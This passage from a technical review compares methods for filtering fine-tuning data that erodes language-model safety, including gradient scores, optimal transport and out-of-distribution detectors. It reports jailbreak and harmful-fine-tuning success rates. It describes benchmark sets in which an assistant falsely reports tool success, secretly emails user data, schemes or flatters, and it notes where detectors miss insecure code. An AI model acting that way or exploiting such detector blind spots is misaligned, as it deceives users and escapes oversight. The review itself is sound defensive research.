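The detector behind these results was poor. With 30% harmful data, its AUROC was 0.687, it caught 59% of the harmful examples, and 54% of the examples it flagged were harmful. If the fine-tuning run used the same settings, SAFT deleted about 980 examples (a third of the data), about 450 of them harmless, and about 18% of the remaining data was still harmful.

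Even so, the resulting model gave slightly fewer harmful answers than one trained only on examples labelled harmless (29.6% against 32.0%). Choi and colleagues conclude that some examples labelled harmless are damaging and that SAFT removes them. SAFT may also remove the most damaging of the examples labelled harmful.

Another experiment used 3,000 dialogues from a different collection, with an unknown share of harmful content and no harmful examples deliberately added. SAFT lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to 14.8%, but removing examples at random lowered it to 16.3%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from training on less data.

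### Safety Optimal Transport: distance between whole datasets

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present Safety Optimal Transport (SOT) in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*. SOT weights every example in an upload to bring the upload as a whole close to safe data and keep it far from harmful data.

Optimal transport measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the weight moved times the distance. Suppose an upload has two examples on a line, A at 1 and B at 8, and the safe reference set has points at 0 and 2. Each of the four points has weight ½. Moving A's weight to 0 and B's weight to 2 takes the least work, ½ × 1 + ½ × 6 = 3.5. If the only harmful reference point is at 9, moving both weights there takes ½ × 8 + ½ × 1 = 4.5.

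SOT looks for the weights that minimise

(1 − α) OT(upload, safe) − α OT(upload, harmful)

where OT is the transport cost and α sets the balance. With α = 0.5, equal weights give 1.75 − 2.25 = −0.5. Putting all the weight on A changes the two costs to 1 and 8, which gives −3.5. SOT therefore shifts weight from B to A, and then deletes the examples with the lowest weights. Nearest-neighbour distance would also favour A, but it scores each example alone. In optimal transport every reference point must receive its share, so a selection that resembles only one kind of safe example is expensive.

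Wang, Li and colleagues measured cosine distance between final-layer activations of the safety-trained model. The safe set was 50 examples from the same task as the upload, and the harmful set was 5,000 question-answer pairs. Each upload had 5,000 examples, 10% of them from attempts to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. Every selection method kept 80% of the data. The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks. DSIR is an older method that compares only how often words and short phrases occur.

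| Filter | SlimOrca (general instructions) | AG News (classification) | MetaMathQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 29.1% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| Random removal | 36.0% | 23.9% | 39.9% | 48.2% |
| SAFT | 39.5% | 36.1% | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| DSIR | 23.5% | 9.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| SOT | 19.7% | 5.4% | 3.3% | 7.4% |

SOT did best on every task, by far more than the random control could explain. DSIR came close without using a language model, but it reduced usefulness more on AG News, where it lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, compared with 85.9% for SOT. With a Gemma model, SOT also lowered accuracy on that task, from 89.9% to 81.8%. SOT took 11 minutes to choose the data, and fine-tuning on the unfiltered data took 38 minutes.

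Across these four tasks and three models, SAFT beat random removal in only 4 of 12 comparisons. This is probably because the main direction of variation in a mixed upload reflects the kind of task, whereas Choi and colleagues had drawn all their examples from one collection of safety questions. Wang, Li and colleagues also plot how many planted examples each filter catches. SAFT catches most of them by the time it has removed about 20% of SlimOrca, which is hard to reconcile with a harmful-answer rate of 39.5%.

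The most useful result for plain distance comes from switching off parts of SOT. The SlimOrca rate was 22.4% with only the pull towards safe task data, but 44.1% with only the push away from harmful data, which was no better than not filtering. The pull therefore accounted for most of SOT's reduction in the rate, and the pull-only version is the closest thing in these experiments to an ordinary OOD filter.

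The filter's performance depended heavily on the choice of safe data. When Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the 50 task examples with general safe answers from a safety dataset, the rate rose to 54.3%, which was worse than with no filter. Those answers often respond to risky questions, so the planted conversations may have looked more similar to them than ordinary instructions did.

### Gradient filters on planted data

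Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tested datasets with a much lower share of unsafe examples. Their method, DABUF, scores each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient of known unsafe examples. They found these known examples by running the Llama Guard classifier over the dataset and checking the examples it flagged, fewer than 200, by hand. They planted either 97 unsafe examples from one source or 65 from another among about 41,700 others, a share of roughly 0.2%, although the paper gives it as below 0.025%. They then deleted the 100 highest-scoring examples, also about 0.2% of the dataset.

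Removing flagged examples before training lowered Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 50% to 5% in the experiment with 65 planted examples, but only from 93.3% to 86.7% in the one with 97. The test sets had 20 and 30 requests respectively, so the second drop is a difference of two answers.

DABUF and Llama Guard each caught 86.4% of the 65 planted examples, with the same precision. Yet the model trained after Llama Guard's filtering still had an attack success rate of 50%. Either the few examples that a filter misses matter a lot, or the runs are very noisy. Pan and colleagues compared DABUF with other filters rather than with random removal, so their results don't show which explanation is right. They also did not measure the models' general usefulness after filtering. Most of the computation goes into calculating a gradient for every example.

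They ran a second test with 150 gender-biased examples among 10,000 short biographies, and again deleted 100 examples. Half of the examples that a filter based on outside embeddings deleted were biased, but the retrained Llama model's bias, measured as a gap between men and women, grew from 0.16 to 0.28. With DABUF, the gap was 0.14. The target answers for this test were biased outputs from a model, so DABUF was tracing a known fault back to the data.

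*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the one-step formula. Refusals usually begin with "I" and compliant answers to harmful requests often begin with "Sure", so GradShield uses the model's preference for "I" over "Sure" on a harmful request as a proxy for safety. It then estimates how much one training step on each example would lower that preference. One harmful request was enough, since scores from single requests correlated at 0.92 with averages over nine others.

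The researchers mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries, so about 9% of the data was harmful. The success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98% without a filter to 1% with GradShield, and the quality of the model's summaries stayed the same. Its accuracy on easy science questions was 94% instead of 97%, but this test had only 100 questions.

GradShield was also tested on 100 planted identity-shifting examples, which teach obedience without harmful content. It reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 1%, averaged over five seeds, while filtering with Llama Guard left it at 53%. This is the best result so far for removing data that a content filter tends to miss. But the planted examples all teach the same habit, which probably makes their gradients unusually similar.

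GradShield sets a separate threshold for each upload, so the share of examples removed varies. Hu and colleagues compared it with other defences rather than with random removal. One round of filtering failed when half of the examples were harmful, leaving an attack success rate of 26%. A second round reduced it to 1%. Computing the scores takes about as long as one epoch of training. GradShield first trains a model on the full upload and filters only if that model fails a safety test, so a contaminated upload requires at least two training runs.

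### SafeTulu: removing a fifth of a real dataset

Reddy and colleagues ran by far the largest removal experiment, without planting any examples in the data. Their gradient score, SimpleLoRIF, uses only the last four blocks of layers. For each layer, it shrinks the gradient to a 32-by-32 grid by random projection, then stores two lists of 32 numbers whose products approximate the grid, which reduces storage from 1,024 numbers to 64.

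The first test used the matched insecure and secure code. When the score was computed with the original models instead of the ones already trained on insecure code, the AUROC fell from 0.604 to 0.552 for Qwen and from 0.865 to 0.431 for Mistral. A filter has to work before training, and at that stage the score was little better than guessing for Qwen and worse than guessing for Mistral.

They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, by how closely their gradients matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers. The scoring used a model of only 0.6 billion parameters and took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Deleting the 20% that matched most closely produced a dataset called SafeTulu. The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds, for attacks that append an optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

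| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Removed by a language-model judge | Two-sided gradients | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The "up to 22%" reduction in the paper's abstract is the relative fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. The 8-billion-parameter model showed a larger relative fall, about 40%, but removing examples at random produced more than two-fifths of that fall. SafeTulu also gave the lowest rates against an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns.

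Removing the flagged examples reduced capability slightly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.5% on GSM8K instead of 68.5%, and OLMo lost 0.8 points on a general knowledge test. The models did not refuse harmless requests much more often.

The right amount to remove was harder to find. For Llama-3.2-1B, the attack success rate fell steadily as the share of examples removed rose to 20%, but it went back up to 39.0% when 40% were removed, slightly above the rate with no filtering. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter eventually starts deleting data that support safety. There are signs of this even at 20%, where SimpleLoRIF deleted about 40% of the examples in two subsets made for safety training. One of the deleted examples they print is a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography.

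The score compares examples only with unsafe answers, so a refusal can score as similar to them because it shares the topic of the answer it replaces. The two-sided version, which subtracts the similarity to refusals, did worse here on all four models, although it should help with this problem, as it did when He and colleagues ranked Alpaca.

The results show that training on the filtered data leaves a model safer than training on the full data. They do not include attack success rates before training on Tulu 3, so it is unclear how much the full data eroded safety.

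### Why a noisy score can still help

A filter can be useful even if it misjudges many individual examples, because the effect of training depends on the whole dataset. Suppose the damage from each example adds up, as in the one-step formula, and a score has a correlation of only 0.3 with damage. If both follow a bell curve, the top 20% of examples by score are on average 0.42 standard deviations more damaging than the dataset as a whole. This difference is small compared with the random variation between individual examples. But over 1,000 deleted examples, the random error in the average is only about 0.03 standard deviations, so removing them is nearly certain to help.

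The argument for partial filtering is weaker when a few examples are enough to do most of the damage. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A filter that catches 95% of 500 planted examples leaves 25, and their effect depends on how much the ordinary data dilute them. In the SAFT experiment, raising the harmful share from 10% to 30% increased the rate of harmful answers by less than six percentage points. Lowering that share only partway should therefore achieve little, unless the filter happens to remove the most damaging examples.

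Deleting examples by mistake also does harm when those examples were helping the model. The embedding filter that widened the gender gap was correct for half of the examples it deleted, compared with the 1.5% expected from random deletion. Its mistakes were probably not random, and it may have deleted the unbiased biographies that most resembled the biased ones.

### From planted to benign-looking data

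Planted examples usually come from a different source than the data around them, so a filter can succeed by recognising the source. Provocative conversations hidden among news headlines or mathematics problems differ from them in topic, vocabulary and format. The success of DSIR, which only counts words and phrases, suggests that these differences were enough for much of the task. Damaging examples in Alpaca or Dolly come from the same source as the rest of the data, so their distance from ordinary task data may not distinguish them.

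Researchers also choose the planted data and the harmful reference set with the same idea of harm in mind. Benign-looking data come without a predefined harm to look for, or labels that would show what a filter missed. The only way to check the filter is to train one model on the data it keeps and another on the data left after deleting the same number of examples at random, then compare the two. In the two experiments above that made this comparison without planted data (SAFT on dialogues and SafeTulu), the filters beat random deletion, but by much smaller margins than SOT achieved on planted data.

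Li and colleagues also report that deleting the examples LARF ranks highest reduces safety erosion from benign-looking data. They caution that filtering cannot prevent this erosion entirely, and recommend combining filtering with changes to the training method. *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs* (2026), which describes a different method from the DataShield of Zhang and colleagues, combines deletion with masking, so that the model does not learn from risky passages in the remaining examples.

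None of these experiments removed examples from a narrowly flawed dataset and then tested for emergent misalignment. Removing examples may be the wrong fix for insecure code, since all 6,000 examples in the original dataset contain the flaw. A provider would have to recognize that the uploaded dataset as a whole is dangerous, which it cannot do by ranking the examples against one another.

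## Tests on labelled harmful and ordinary text

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance can compare an upload with examples from elsewhere, so they might detect a flaw that the whole upload shares. Several research groups have tested them on text labelled as harmful or ordinary. These tests don't require fine-tuning a model on the text, so they can cover many more kinds of harm than the training experiments do. They measure whether a score identifies harmful content, which may not be the content that erodes refusals.

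### MOOD: seven failures held out of training

Existing safety classifiers were trained on so many kinds of harmful text that it is hard to find a kind that is new to them. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on a deliberately restricted dataset, as described in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. The dataset contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The requests come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm. A language model answered them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each answer was.

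Seven kinds of failure appear only in the test data. Jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, for instance by encoding it. In one set of tool-use conversations, the assistant reports success after a tool returns an error. In another, it secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone. Other sets contain scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user. The last set has 1,998 examples from the insecure-code data that Betley and colleagues used to produce emergent misalignment.

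For the Mahalanobis score, Feng and colleagues fitted a mean and covariance matrix to the classifier's own final-layer activations on safe conversations, taken at the last token. They then added the score to the classifier's output:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is the largest value that does not lower recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. At the threshold used, the detector flags 1% (about 22) of the 2,160 ordinary safe test conversations. The table gives recall for a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B.

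| Test set | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
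| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Mean | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance raised mean recall, which includes the familiar unsafe conversations, from 38.8% to 44.8%. On the seven held-out failures alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, with jailbreaks and scheming accounting for about three-fifths of the gain. Recall rose for all six models that Feng and colleagues tried, by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. The size of the gain depends on the threshold, and grew from 1.2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5% to 12.2 points at 2%.

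The choice of activations mattered even more. When Feng and colleagues measured distance in Gemma's activations before the classifier training, mean recall rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on how they pooled the tokens. The useful distances therefore came from a model already trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations using labelled examples of both, whereas an OOD detector is usually expected to need only ordinary data.

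### Insecure code and harmless Swahili

Flagging 1% of conversations at random would catch 1% of the insecure code. The classifier alone caught none, so it apparently rated vulnerable code as more clearly safe than many ordinary conversations. Combining it with Mahalanobis distance caught 1.8%, and no method caught more than 3.7% on any of the six models. When the other six failures were added to the classifier's training data, recall on insecure code rose to 10.2% for the largest Gemma model but stayed below 5% for the other five models.

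The insecure code may still have had a large Mahalanobis distance, which Feng and colleagues report only in combination with the classifier. In their plot of activations from a Qwen classifier, ordinary safe and unsafe conversations lie roughly along one line, and insecure code lies well away from it. The distance, multiplied by λ, may have been too small to outweigh the classifier's confidence that the code was safe. A high recall would also have been hard to interpret, because MOOD has no matching set of secure code, so a detector could succeed just by distinguishing code from other text.

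Perplexity failed here and on the two tool tests. Averaging over tokens probably diluted the signal, since a tool conversation contains only a few improbable tokens, while the extreme flattery contains many.

To test the detectors on unusual but harmless text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of the 500 test conversations, the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. At the same threshold, the Mahalanobis version flagged almost none of the insecure code. A provider using it would turn away most customers whose language was missing from the reference set.

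Feng and colleagues then added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set. The share of Swahili flagged fell to 7.6%, and mean recall on the harmful sets stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can have this much effect because the distance along each direction is divided by the reference set's standard deviation. Suppose 10,000 reference examples have a variance of 0.01 along some direction, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, and Swahili conversations lie 10 units from the mean. Their distance in that direction is 10/0.1 = 100. Adding 20 of them barely moves the mean but raises the variance to about 0.21, which cuts the distance to about 22.

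This is encouraging for a developer who can check unusual data and add the harmless examples to the reference set. But twenty flawed examples that went unnoticed in the reference set could likewise make thousands of similar ones look much more ordinary.

### Neighbourhood statistics from three encoders

Mahalanobis distance compares each text with a single mean. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with many local comparisons. Its method, T3, uses three outside embedding models, each of which turns a text into a vector of length 1. T3 draws a ball around each reference vector, just large enough to reach that vector's k nearest reference neighbours. It then records whether a new text falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it.

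In the earlier worked example, with k = 1, each of the four reference points gets a ball of radius 1. The point (2, 0) lies inside two of these balls. The point (0, 0), in the gap between the clusters, lies inside none, so T3 would treat it as unusual even though its Mahalanobis distance is zero.

T3 also draws a ball around the new text, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other texts under test. It records whether any reference texts fall inside the ball and what share of the reference texts do. This makes four numbers per encoder and twelve in all. A final model, fitted only to the numbers for ordinary text, scores how unusual the new text's twelve numbers are.

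The ordinary text came from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and, according to an appendix, HH-RLHF. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the better version of T3 had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.99. Ganguly and colleagues also tested classic distances on vectors from one of the three encoders. The table compares the AUROCs.

| Harmful text | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
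| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| HASOC (hate speech) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
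| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| XSTest (harmful requests) | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

T3 was clearly better than the plain distances on every collection, but it was much weaker on harmful requests than on toxic text. On XSTest, it did little better than guessing.

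Ganguly and colleagues also report a false positive rate, which they define as the share of safe text flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful text. Some of the published values cannot fit this definition. One test used 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones and gave a rate of 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46 but is not a whole number of prompts out of 250. The values appear to be the share of harmful text that the detector misses when it flags 5% of safe text. If so, T3 missed between 2% and 19% of the toxic text, and Mahalanobis distance missed 99.8% of AdvBench.

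Much of T3's success depends on testing many texts at once. Without the two statistics that use neighbours from the test data, it missed 21% to 35% of harmful text on four collections, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% with all four statistics. Fine-tuning data arrive as a batch, so a provider could compute the same statistics. But a few harmful examples scattered through a large upload would mostly have ordinary examples as neighbours, so the statistics might be much less informative.

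T3's results on specialised topics are also less impressive than they look, because a detector could do well in these tests by recognising the topic. T3 had an AUROC of 0.996 for harmful requests about code and 0.998 for harmful requests about personnel matters, but the ordinary text in these tests was general instruction data. Ganguly and colleagues note that nearly every method is close to perfect at telling mathematics problems from texts about cooking or philosophy.

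No method worked when topic and wording didn't help distinguish harmful text from safe text. Ganguly and colleagues tested pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, treating the answer that people preferred as safe and the rejected one as harmful. The two answers in a pair typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. They blame the labels, since many of the preferred answers contain profanity. That is a fair objection, but vulnerable and secure versions of the same program are probably about as similar as these answers, so the methods may fail to separate them too.

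### What an AUROC of 0.27 means

An AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench means that a randomly chosen harmful request had a 27% chance of lying further from the reference mean than a randomly chosen ordinary text. Suppose two harmful requests have distances of 2 and 3, and three ordinary texts have distances of 1, 4 and 5. The harmful request has the larger distance in two of the six possible pairs of a harmful request and an ordinary text, so the AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33.

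Harmful texts in AdvBench tend to lie nearer the mean than ordinary texts, so flagging the nearest texts instead of the farthest would raise the AUROC from 0.27 to 0.73. The same change would lower the AUROC on toxic text from 0.62–0.73 to 0.27–0.38. To choose the right direction, a provider would have to know in advance what kind of harmful text to expect, and OOD detection is attractive mainly because it is supposed to work without that knowledge.

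The two groups probably differ in form. AdvBench consists of short, plainly worded instructions, and so does much of the reference set. Ordinary examples also include long passages and unusual tasks, which can lie far from the mean. Toxic posts from social media do not look like instructions. If so, the distance mainly measures how much a text resembles a typical instruction, and whether that helps detect harmful text depends on where the text came from.

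### Why the same paper also reports 0.944

In an illustration near the start of their paper, Ganguly and colleagues compare 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.944 and plain Euclidean distance 0.733. The gap between 0.944 and the AdvBench result is partly because toxic text was easier for Mahalanobis distance to detect throughout. But 0.944 is also far higher than any result for toxic text in their own table.

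The choice of safe text may explain some of this. A companion illustration with the same number of safe texts uses Alpaca alone. Texts from a single collection in a uniform style cluster more tightly than a mixture, so text from elsewhere stands out more. Ganguly and colleagues do not name the source of the illustration's toxic text, so it is unclear how much its style differed from Alpaca's.

Another possibility is that they computed the mean and covariance from the same 10,000 safe texts that they then scored. The description of the illustration mentions no separate safe texts for testing. A covariance matrix for 1,024 coordinates estimated from 10,000 texts partly fits chance features of those texts, so they score lower than new texts from the same source. If the embeddings were Gaussian, the average squared distance would be about 1,024 for the texts used in fitting and about 1,141 for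 new ones. Distance would then separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.96, even though neither contains anything toxic. Real embeddings are less regular than Gaussian data, so the effect would probably be smaller, but it could still be substantial.

The table is the better guide for a provider, because it uses held-out safe text from several collections.

### Distances in a model's own answers

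Plain Mahalanobis distance did much better in a study by Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fitted it to activations for about 206,000 safe examples and tested it on harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful text from ToxiGen, and attacks from HarmBench. The table gives averages over the three test sets.

| Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis recall at 5% false positives | Local method AUROC | Supervised probe AUROC |
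|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 | 26.4% | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.892 | 45.8% | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.913 | 40.9% | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 45.8% | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.843 | 42.1% | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.901 | 64.1% | 0.904 | 0.983 |

The local method is one of two that Chen and colleagues propose. It re-expresses each activation vector as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and groups the safe texts into clusters that tend to use the same few features. It learns which features each cluster uses and scores a new text by how badly those features reconstruct its activations. Using the local method made little difference to the AUROC, except on GPT-oss-20B and the small Qwen model. The supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe text, had a much higher AUROC than both methods on every model.

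Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.25 on BeaverTails in the T3 tests, so something about Chen and colleagues' set-up must suit it better. One likely reason is that they let the model answer each request and took the activations at the last token of the answer, rather than from the request itself. A safety-trained model refuses many harmful requests, and the activations at the end of a refusal probably differ considerably from those at the end of an ordinary answer. The distance may therefore have detected the model's own refusals. A provider could not count on the same signal in fine-tuning data, because the answers are already written and, in safety-eroding data, most of them are not refusals.

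The reference set also included the safe portions of the test benchmarks, so the ordinary test texts resembled the reference texts. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two new sources, the AUROC of their simpler local method fell from 0.76–0.94 to 0.27–0.75, and it was below 0.5 for three of the six models. They did not run Mahalanobis distance in that test, but the Swahili result gives little reason to expect it to do better.

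Wider comparisons also found no detector that was reliably best. *NLP-ADBench* compared 19 detectors on eight text datasets, and none was best on all of them. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detectors on failures in teams of AI agents, a different task from finding harmful text. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples, struggled with subtle faults and performed less well when the agents ran on different language models.

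### From harmful content to harmful training

Training on a handful of openly harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, so for these examples a content label is a reasonable stand-in for the effect of training. The plain distances did badly at matching these labels. But the GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues used already caught such examples, so distance can add little here.

The effect of a fine-tuning example on safety behaviour depends on whether the answer complies or refuses, so a label on the request alone is not enough to predict even the direction of that effect. T3's tests on harmful requests score only the request, so both kinds of example get the same score. MOOD avoids this problem by scoring whole conversations.

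MOOD's insecure-code test is the most direct evidence on narrowly flawed data, and the combined detector did badly on it. The label "insecure" would not, in general, reliably identify data that damages a model, since the same code did much less damage when the request presented it as course material.

The content of fine-tuning data and its effect on safety differ most when the data look benign. T3's tests label Alpaca and Dolly as ordinary text, so its AUROC rises when it gives them low scores, even though training on either dataset can erode refusals. A detector could therefore score perfectly on these tests while passing the data that a provider most needs help identifying.

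A score that did badly on every test above could still be useful for ranking benign-looking data if it responded to features such as list formatting. He and colleagues made random Alpaca examples much more damaging by turning the answers into lists, which would not change any content label.

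## Reference sets from model activations and from outside embeddings

A distance-based detector needs a space, which is the kind of vector that represents each text, and a reference set, which is the examples it measures distance from. The two are easy to confuse because a phrase such as "distance from normal activations" specifies both at once, but changing either one alone can change the result. Wang, Li and colleagues kept the same activations and replaced 50 examples of the customer's task with general safe answers, and their filter went from very useful to worse than no filter. When Roh and colleagues changed only the encoder, different recordings from the same set counted as close to harmful speech.

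The methods described so far combine the two choices in several ways.

| Method | Space | Reference examples | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 (Ganguly and colleagues) | Three outside embedding models | Ordinary instructions and answers | Far from them |
| MOOD detector (Feng and colleagues) | Activations of a safety classifier | Safe conversations | Far from them |
| SOT (Wang, Li and colleagues) | Activations of the safety-trained model | Safe task data and harmful answers | Far from the safe data, near the harmful answers |
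| LARF (Li and colleagues) | Activations of the model to be fine-tuned | Refusals and harmful answers | Nearer to the harmful answers |
| DataShield (Zhang and colleagues) | Activations of the model to be fine-tuned | The model's own answers | Different from them in the direction of compliance |

### Practical differences between the spaces

Computing activations requires the model's parameters, which a provider has but a customer or outside auditor of a closed model usually does not. Anyone with the text can compute outside embeddings.

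Outside embeddings also take less computation. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 27 times as much computation per text as a 300-million-parameter embedding model. Extracting activations still takes little computation compared with fine-tuning, because training on a text takes about three times as much as processing it, and a fine-tuning job often goes through the data several times.

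The main argument for activations is that they depend on the model to be trained. An outside embedding gives an example the same score for every model, yet the same data can affect two models very differently. For example, when Springer and colleagues trained two models on school mathematics problems with LoRA, one became much more harmful and the other did not change. A score that ignores the model cannot predict both results. Activations can differ between the two models, although they leave out the error signal.

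This dependence on the model makes activations harder to reuse. Two models may both produce vectors of 4,096 numbers, but the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in the other, so a mean and covariance matrix fitted to one model are useless for the other. The whole reference set has to be run again whenever a developer releases a new version of a model or a customer fine-tunes a model for a second time, because the starting model has changed. With outside embeddings, the provider only has to process new reference examples, until someone replaces the embedding model. Rankings carry over between models better than vectors. Examples that He and colleagues selected with one model's activations also damaged other models, so a provider may not need to score every upload separately for each model.

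### Recognising text from elsewhere

A general-purpose representation can be better than a specialised one at spotting text unlike the reference set. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured distances with the original RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and with versions they had fine-tuned to classify the reference texts. The original is much like an outside embedding model here because it has not been adapted to the data. The table gives AUROCs for four of their nine comparisons, using standard classification training for the fine-tuned version.

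| Reference text | Foreign text | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, original | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.990 | 0.961 | 0.988 | 0.951 |
| Film reviews | Short excerpts from film reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
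| News stories | News stories in other categories | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

The original model detected foreign text almost perfectly whenever it came from a different collection. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the original RoBERTa puts each collection's vectors in their own tight cluster. Fine-tuning splits the reference cluster into one cluster per class and spreads these apart, and foreign texts then tend to land between them. Longer fine-tuning made detection worse. With one training method, the Mahalanobis AUROC for the reasoning-test sentences fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten.

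The result reversed when both groups of text came from the same collection of news stories. Their vectors overlapped in the original model, and Mahalanobis distance missed 94% of out-of-distribution stories at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution ones. Fine-tuning helped because the model had to learn differences between news categories. The BERT experiment by Ren, Fort and colleagues points to the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues likewise found that distances became useful only after they had trained a classifier on safe and unsafe conversations.

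Benign-looking data are more like the news stories than the film reviews, so an outside embedding that mainly registers the source of a text is of little use for detecting them. Activations from a safety-trained chat model might work better, because that model had to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But this training covered openly harmful requests, and it may not help with benign-looking data such as a list of health tips.

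### Registering what the model does with a text

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is handling a text in an unusual way. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The reference set held only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set held harder questions with Bob-like names and other Alice-like names. An outside embedding would have had no basis for telling the two groups of names apart unless they also differed in some other way, because only the fine-tuning had given them different meanings.

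Mahalanobis distance on activations had a mean AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results varied widely by task. On arithmetic, the average AUROC over all the detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for each kind of problem and each model. On questions about city populations and text sentiment, Llama's averages were 0.49 and 0.53, even though it had learned both ways of answering them. Changing the distance formula made little difference. The AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance and a neighbour-based score had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets and layers.

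The detector did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the correct and faulty rules give the same answer, and 0.790 on questions where they give different answers. The detector apparently detected which of the model's two modes was active.

Outside embeddings cannot do this, but the ability is of limited use for screening data. Johnston and colleagues computed the activations after the models had learned the faulty behaviour. Before that training, the models had no special associations with the names, so the activations would have contained no such signal. The experiment is better evidence for using activations to monitor a fine-tuned model than for using them to check uploaded data.

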